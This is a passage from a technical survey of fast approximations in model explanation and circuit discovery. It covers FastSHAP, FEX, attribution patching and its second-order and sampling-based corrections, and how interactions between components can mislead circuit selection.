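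Computing exact Shapley values for images was infeasible, so the image test instead removed or kept the highest-scoring regions and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. FastSHAP did best of eight methods when these regions were removed, but a version of Kernel SHAP did better when they were kept. The predictions in this test came from another network, trained to imitate the original classifier on partly hidden images. The results therefore apply to the original classifier only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

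Explaining 1,000 small photographs took Kernel SHAP more than seven hours and FastSHAP about two seconds, after nearly twelve hours of training.

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) introduced FEX, a network trained on the real model's outputs for masked inputs. The network gives each feature a probability of being kept. During training, FEX draws subsets of features from these probabilities, runs the real model on them, and scores each subset by dividing the model's output by the number of features kept. It then adjusts the probabilities to raise the average score. After training, the network explains a new input in one pass, without calling the real model.

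The stated target is different, because Pan and colleagues define a feature's exact importance as the sum of the scores of all subsets that contain it. In the three-feature model, this gives 2.18 for A, 2.18 for B and 1.43 for C. But the network reaches the highest possible average score, 0.9, by always keeping only A or always keeping only B. Its explanation would then be 1 for one of them and 0 for the other, although their exact importances are equal. FEX has additional training terms that may prevent such an extreme result, but raising the average score still favors finding one high-scoring subset over reproducing the exact importances.

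A comparison with the exact totals on small inputs would have shown how much this matters, but Pan and colleagues compared FEX with other approximate explainers. For the table, they masked parts of 5,000 photographs in order of importance and averaged the real classifier's accuracy over all stages of masking. AttLRP is an explainer designed for transformers.

| Explainer | Training photographs | Most important parts masked first (lower is better) | Least important parts masked first (higher is better) |
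| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEX | 1.3 million | **0.322** | **0.730** |
| FEX | 50,000 | 0.357 | 0.689 |
| FastSHAP | 50,000 | 0.459 | 0.708 |
| AttLRP | none | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| Random order | none | 0.635 | 0.579 |

FEX did best on both measures with the larger training set. With equal training sets, it was better than FastSHAP on one measure and slightly worse on the other. These tests use the real classifier, but their results are averaged over thousands of photographs and many stages of masking, so they don't show whether any particular subset was sufficient.

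### How a close match can give the wrong subset

Consider a made-up model with ten features, of which only A and B affect the output. In the same notation as the three-feature model, the real model and its substitute differ slightly:

$$f = 0.51a + 0.49b, \qquad \hat f = 0.49a + 0.51b, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

| Features kept | Real output | Substitute's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | **0.51** | 0.49 |
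| B | 0.49 | **0.51** |
| A, B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average error over the ten feature scores is 0.004, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.999. Over all possible masks, the substitute reaches an $R^2$ of 0.998. Yet one tiny error would lead an explainer that relies on the substitute to return {B}, which is insufficient, and reject {A}, which is sufficient.

Comparing the models' predictions on the full input would not reveal the problem, because both output 1.00. Screening by average accuracy could also miss it. If a small model's explanations were as accurate as the real model's on 90 of 100 inputs and half as accurate on the other ten, they would be 95% as accurate on average and pass a 90% threshold. A user who received one of the ten bad explanations would have no warning.

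The simplest safeguard is to run the real model on the final subset. Here the real output for {B} is 0.49, so the explainer rejects that subset. Checking baseline sufficiency this way adds only one model call, but probabilistic sufficiency needs a fresh sample of calls and robust sufficiency needs a verifier.

This check stops the explainer from accepting a subset that fails under the chosen replacement rule, but it does not find the subset that the substitute missed. After rejecting {B}, the explainer might add the next feature and return {A, B}. That subset passes, but it is twice as large as necessary, and the explainer never ran the real model on {A} alone. Testing the removal of each feature with real calls would find {A} here, since removing B leaves an output of 0.51. It would not help if the substitute had left A out of the candidate subset, as AttriBoT's small model can do when it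 prunes sentences.

Measuring how often this happens requires running the exact explainer on some inputs and comparing the subsets themselves. The procedure for GPT-4o already runs the exact explainer on up to 50 inputs per task, so it could record whether the most important words match, in addition to the average accuracy. Even if all 50 matched, the mismatch rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

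## Gradient estimates of interventions inside language models

Some researchers try to find which internal components of a language model produce a behavior. These components include attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and neurons in MLP layers, which process each position separately. As with pixels and words, testing each component exactly takes a separate run of the model, so researchers often estimate the results from gradients.

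A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). A model reads a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom came home, Tom handed a key to" and should continue with "Ann". Activation patching measures how much one component contributes:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record a score $M$, such as its preference for "Ann" over "Tom".
2. Run it on an altered sentence with the names swapped, and save every component's activation (the numbers it outputs).
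3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one component's activation $a$ with its value from the altered sentence, $a+\delta$.

The component's exact effect is the change in the score:

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

Step 3 takes one run per component. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has only 144 attention heads but 32,491 connections between components, so testing every connection takes 32,491 runs per sentence. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient of the score by the difference between the two activations:

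$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components the model has.

Researchers usually want a circuit, a set of components that they test for whether it preserves a behavior by itself. They keep the activations of the components in the set $C$ and replace all the others, for example with average values or with values from the altered sentence. A successful circuit is therefore a sufficient subset made of components instead of input features. A common measure of its faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that it preserves:

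$$\frac{M(C) - M(\emptyset)}{M(\text{all}) - M(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M(\emptyset)$ is the score when every component is replaced. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit scores 1 and the circuit scores 2.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

### How a flat gradient hides a large effect

A Taylor expansion shows what attribution patching leaves out:

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + r$$

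The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score, which describe how the gradient changes with the activation. The remainder $r$ contains the higher-order terms. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so it works well if the score changes almost linearly between the two activations. The error grows quickly with the size of the replacement, since doubling $\delta$ doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

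Suppose an attention head outputs a single number $a$, and a later unit applies GELU, a common activation function, to it. GELU multiplies $a$ by $\Phi(a)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $a$. The score is the later unit's output. The head outputs −0.75 on the original sentence and 2 on the altered one, so $\delta = 2.75$.

The unit's output rises from −0.17 to 1.95, an exact effect of 2.12. The unit starts near GELU's lowest point, at an input of about −0.75, where the slope is only 0.0008, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.002 and would rank the head as almost irrelevant.

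A badly chosen score can make the gradient estimate zero for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this happens with KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any replacement, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. They used scores such as the model's preference for the correct answer instead.

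### Why rough estimates can find known circuits

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to the connections between components and kept those with the largest estimated effects, a method they called edge attribution patching (EAP). They tested it on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand: IOI, completing the documentation of a Python function, and ending a sentence about a war with a year later than its start.

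On two of the three tasks, EAP recovered the known circuits better than ACDC, an automated method based on exact patching. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence as its score.

EAP's individual estimates were much less accurate. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large as the exact effects on average. For the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined, the score changed quickly at first and then leveled off as they moved the activation toward its altered value. The gradient at the starting point therefore overestimated the full change, the opposite of what happens in the GELU example.

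These results are compatible because finding a circuit only requires the right connections to rank above the others. Suppose six connections have exact effects of 5, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and estimated effects of 2, 5, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The $R^2$ is only 0.29, but both lists rank the same three connections highest. Something similar seems to have happened on the IOI task, where only six connections outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25.

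The recovery test also measures agreement with circuits that people found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. A method can match such a circuit without estimating any component's effect correctly, and it can score worse for finding a real component that people missed.

Using EAP to remove most connections and then running ACDC on the rest gave better results on the Python task. The approximate search is followed by exact tests, which remove connections that EAP wrongly kept but cannot restore those it wrongly removed.

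### Repairs to the gradient

*AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons gradient estimates miss components. First, attention weights can saturate, which flattens the gradient, so the paper recomputes those weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. Second, a component's large positive and negative effects can nearly cancel, and small errors in either can then make the estimate close to zero. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass makes such components easier to detect. To check for components that are still missed, the paper patches random groups of low-ranked components and uses the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

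Integrated gradients can also reduce the error, by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the GELU example, averaging at two points gives 2.17, close to the exact 2.12. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish two ways of applying this to a whole model. The first changes one head's activation at a time, and its estimate approaches that head's exact effect as the number of points grows. With ten points, this takes 10,240 backward passes per sentence for a model with 1,024 heads, whereas exact patching needs only 1,024 runs. The second, called EAP-IG, changes all activations together, so ten points take only ten backward passes, but its scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions with the others.

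*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for calculating it, treating some nonlinear parts of the model as constants. For GELU, it holds $\Phi(a)$ fixed, which raises the slope in the example from 0.0008 to 0.23 and the estimate from 0.002 to 0.62. The new estimate is still less than a third of the exact effect, but the head no longer looks irrelevant.

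They compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI sentences. The table shows correlations with the exact effects.

| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, attention outputs | 0.395 | 0.569 |

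RelP's gains over the ordinary gradient were by far the largest for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models, and modest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. RelP was slightly worse for attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where the ordinary gradient already worked well. A high correlation doesn't mean the estimates are the right size, since a method that estimated every component's effect at a third of its exact value would have a correlation of 1.

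In a separate test on subject-verb agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept only the selected components of a small model and measured how much of its performance remained. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten points.

Good results on these standard tasks don't always carry over to other tasks. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied why seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters make mistakes when closing parentheses in code. In preliminary trials, fast approximations such as EAP did not produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so they used exact patching and tested only attention heads to limit the computation. They give no figures for the failed trials and do not mention RelP, so their report is weak evidence about how often fast methods fail. It does show that researchers can detect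 a bad approximation by testing the finished circuit.

### The rest of the network causes most of the error

Zhang and Wang found that the error in attribution patching depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds, and less on the curvature of the component being patched (for example, the curvature of a neuron's activation function). In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network's response differed from the component's own curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving the estimates uncorrected.

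The GELU example has the same structure. The head's output is a number, and all the curvature comes from the later unit, so inspecting the head alone would not reveal the problem.

Zhang and Wang therefore calculate the second term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network and add it to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Writing out the full Hessian would take far too much memory, but the correction only needs the product $H\delta$. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ gives this product directly. In the GELU example, the second derivative is 0.433, so the correction is $\tfrac12 \times 0.433 \times 2.75^2 = 1.64$. This raises the estimate from 0.002 to 1.64, while the exact effect is 2.12.

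The same term gives a reliability score, which compares the size of the correction with the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is reliable, and a score of 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. The score in the GELU example is about 770. In a real model, GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names had an exact effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was $(0.404 - 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32$, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3.

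As a general warning, the score flags most bad estimates but also many good ones. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from the model Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Nearly two thirds of the flags were false alarms. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects, which matter least for choosing a circuit.

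The score can also miss errors because it ignores the remainder $r$. Zhang and Wang prove a bound on $r$, but it depends on how fast the Hessian changes between the two activations, which a user would have to estimate. When they estimated this rate from three points, the resulting bound held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 small and 95% for Gemma-2-2B.

### When the correction overshoots

For a large replacement, the second-order correction can make the estimate worse. If the altered sentence moved $a$ to 10 instead of 2 in the GELU example, the exact effect would be 10.2, but the corrected estimate would be 25.0, further from the truth than the original estimate of 0.008. The correction assumes that the slope keeps increasing at its initial rate, but GELU soon becomes almost a straight line.

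Zhang and Wang reduce the error by dividing the replacement into $K$ equal steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one. According to their theory, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. For the original replacement from −0.75 to 2, two steps give an estimate of 2.20, reducing the error from 0.49 to 0.08.

The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the factual task, the model has to complete a statement of fact.

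| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

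The five-step correction nearly eliminated the error on two of the three IOI tests. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Using five steps removed this added error but was only slightly more accurate than plain attribution patching.

The factual results are harder to explain. In theory, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Gemma-2-2B both stopped at an error of about 41%. Too few steps may not be the reason, since on Pythia-410M integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. The reference may be measuring something slightly different from what the two methods estimate, which would explain why they agree with each other but not with the reference. Zhang and Wang don't discuss this possibility.

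Better estimates improved the choice of components. On the war-year task, the five heads that attribution patching ranked highest in GPT-2 small included 70% of the true top five on average, and the five-step correction raised this to 83%. Zhang and Wang also tested whole circuits on a public benchmark, which measures how much performance circuits of different sizes recover and how closely they match the full model. The five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six combinations of model and task.

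### Is the correction cheaper than exact patching?

Zhang and Wang report that a one-step correction takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. To save time, they suggest correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of components and lowered the median error by only 10% to 30%, while correcting every attention head lowered it by 72% to 90%.

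The low cost depends on correcting many components in one pass, which is difficult to do accurately. If the calculation changes all components at once, the result for component $i$ is

$$\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

This includes the component's interactions with every other component and its own curvature, $\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i$. Calculating the curvature alone requires a separate product for each component, and each product takes more computation than an exact run.

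*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), another study with two of the same researchers, timed several methods on single layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took about 169 seconds per layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. On another model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because a graphics processor can run many exact measurements together.

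These timings depend on the hardware and the program, and the calculation in *When Attribution Patching Lies* covers more components at once. But the timings weaken the case for second-order corrections, because a user with enough compute to calculate one for every component separately usually has enough for exact patching. The same applies to the reliability score, which requires the same product.

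### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues propose using the computation for exact measurements instead. Each one replaces an estimate with the true effect and also gives the estimate's error. Errors on the same sentence often have the same sign, so measuring a few of them can help correct all the remaining estimates.

With a budget of 256 exact measurements per layer, the method works as follows:

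1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight groups, and measure eight random neurons from each group exactly, for a total of 64.
3. Take the median error of those 64 estimates and add it to the estimates of all the neurons not measured.
4. Use the other 192 measurements on the largest remaining estimates.

The median is useful because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.124. Adding the mean would make most estimates worse. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

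The 64 neurons also have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the overall error in eight of the nine combinations.

The table compares the methods on Gemma-2-9B by their total error, as a percentage of the total size of all exact effects, and their time per layer.

| Method | IOI | Factual | Subject-verb agreement |
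| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 1.47%, 0.3 s | 1.83%, 0.3 s | 1.40%, 0.3 s |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates only | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31%, 169 s | 1.76%, 169 s | 0.93%, 170 s |
| Median correction with 256 measurements | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

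Given the same amount of time, the median correction had 16% to 26% less average error than measuring only the largest estimates. The method also reduced the error by 11% to 24% on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Whether this saves time depends on the required accuracy. To get the total error on the IOI task below 1%, measuring only the effects with the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds per layer, while the median correction took 2.1 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact measurements reached 1% in 0.4 seconds, faster than the correction. On the factual task, the correction did not reach the 1% target.

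The errors in the table are also small to begin with. Both budgeted methods found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so a researcher who only wants a list of those neurons would gain little from the correction. It matters more when the goal is to measure the sizes of the effects.

### Paying for the correction over many sentences

The error in a component's estimated effect also tends to recur across sentences from the same task. Zhang and colleagues therefore made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 sentences and calculated the average error for each head they measured. They then used these errors to correct the heads' estimated average effects on 100 new sentences, without making exact measurements on those sentences.

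On the factual task, the method reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the IOI task in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because it measured heads only on sentences where their estimates were large, and the errors of those estimates were different on other sentences.

The initial measurements took between 6 and 18 minutes for each model and task, including the time to load the model and learn the corrections. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for this time after roughly 500 to 2,700 sentences. They also used the learned errors to choose which heads to measure on each new sentence. Where that worked, it needed 1,900 to 24,000 sentences to make up for the time at the smallest budget. For an analysis of 100 sentences, measuring the heads with the largest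 estimates was always the better use of time. Both ranges are projections from measured times, since the evaluation covered only 100 sentences.

Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates of individual components' effects don't imply a faithful circuit. In one of their tests, a variant of the method reduced the average error by 11% but lowered recall of the ten most influential heads from 99.2% to 97.0%.

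### Correct effects, wrong circuit

Even exact effects can lead to the wrong circuit, because each one measures what happens when a single component changes and all the others stay as they were. The effect of changing two components $i$ and $j$ together also includes their interaction, which is approximately

$$\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

In the three-feature model from the discussion of Batched Gradient SIS, the output falls only when A and B are both masked, so the fall comes entirely from their interaction. Masking either one alone has no effect, and the second-order corrections for A and B are also 0. Even exact estimates of their separate effects would therefore miss the interaction.

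*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the effect of patching a set of components includes interactions among every pair and larger group in the set, so the components' individual scores may not predict it.

Language models contain such backups. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do most of the copying of the correct name on the IOI task, and others take over if those three fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the model's preference for the correct name, which is 2.57 when all heads are working. Removing the three main heads lowers it by only 0.28. Removing the main heads and eight backups together lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven heads' exact individual effects (0.67).

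Rai and colleagues found similar redundancy in Pythia-6.9b. They could raise its accuracy on the hardest parentheses task to nearly 100% by amplifying four attention heads, or by amplifying four entirely different ones.

A method's agreement with individual effects can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of its circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of the 10% of components that RelP and EAP-IG rank highest. When average values replaced the circuit's activations, a measure of how much the model depends on the circuit was 0.14 for RelP and 0.59 for EAP-IG, averaged over six tasks. Using zeros instead gave 0.11 and 0.56. EAP-IG may do better because it changes all components together, so its scores reflect some of their interactions. RelP's circuits may still be sufficient for the tasks despite the low values, since the rest of the model might also be able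 to do them.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) scores components by their average effect across many sets in which they interact. While testing a set, the method holds certain later activations at their original values, so backup components outside the set cannot hide its effect. This accounts for interactions that individual scores miss, without testing every possible set.

*FlyHack* (2026) separates errors in the estimates from the problem of combining components. It ranks 604 connections in a simulation of a fly's visual system, a network whose wiring follows a map of a fly's brain. It then keeps the top-ranked connections, sets the others to zero, and checks whether the network still detects the direction of motion in at least six of eight video clips. With EAP's ranking, the network needed all 604 connections. With exact individual effects, it needed a median of 320, the same as with integrated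 gradients. More accurate scores greatly reduced the number of connections needed, but even exact ones did not produce a small circuit, and the network may not have one for this task.

Replacing the connections outside the circuit with average values instead of zeros seemed to give much smaller circuits. A search that added connections one at a time found circuits that passed the test in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 circuits contained any path from the network's light receptors to its output. The replacement values came from the same video clips and carried information about the motion, so the network could pass the test without using the circuit to detect motion.
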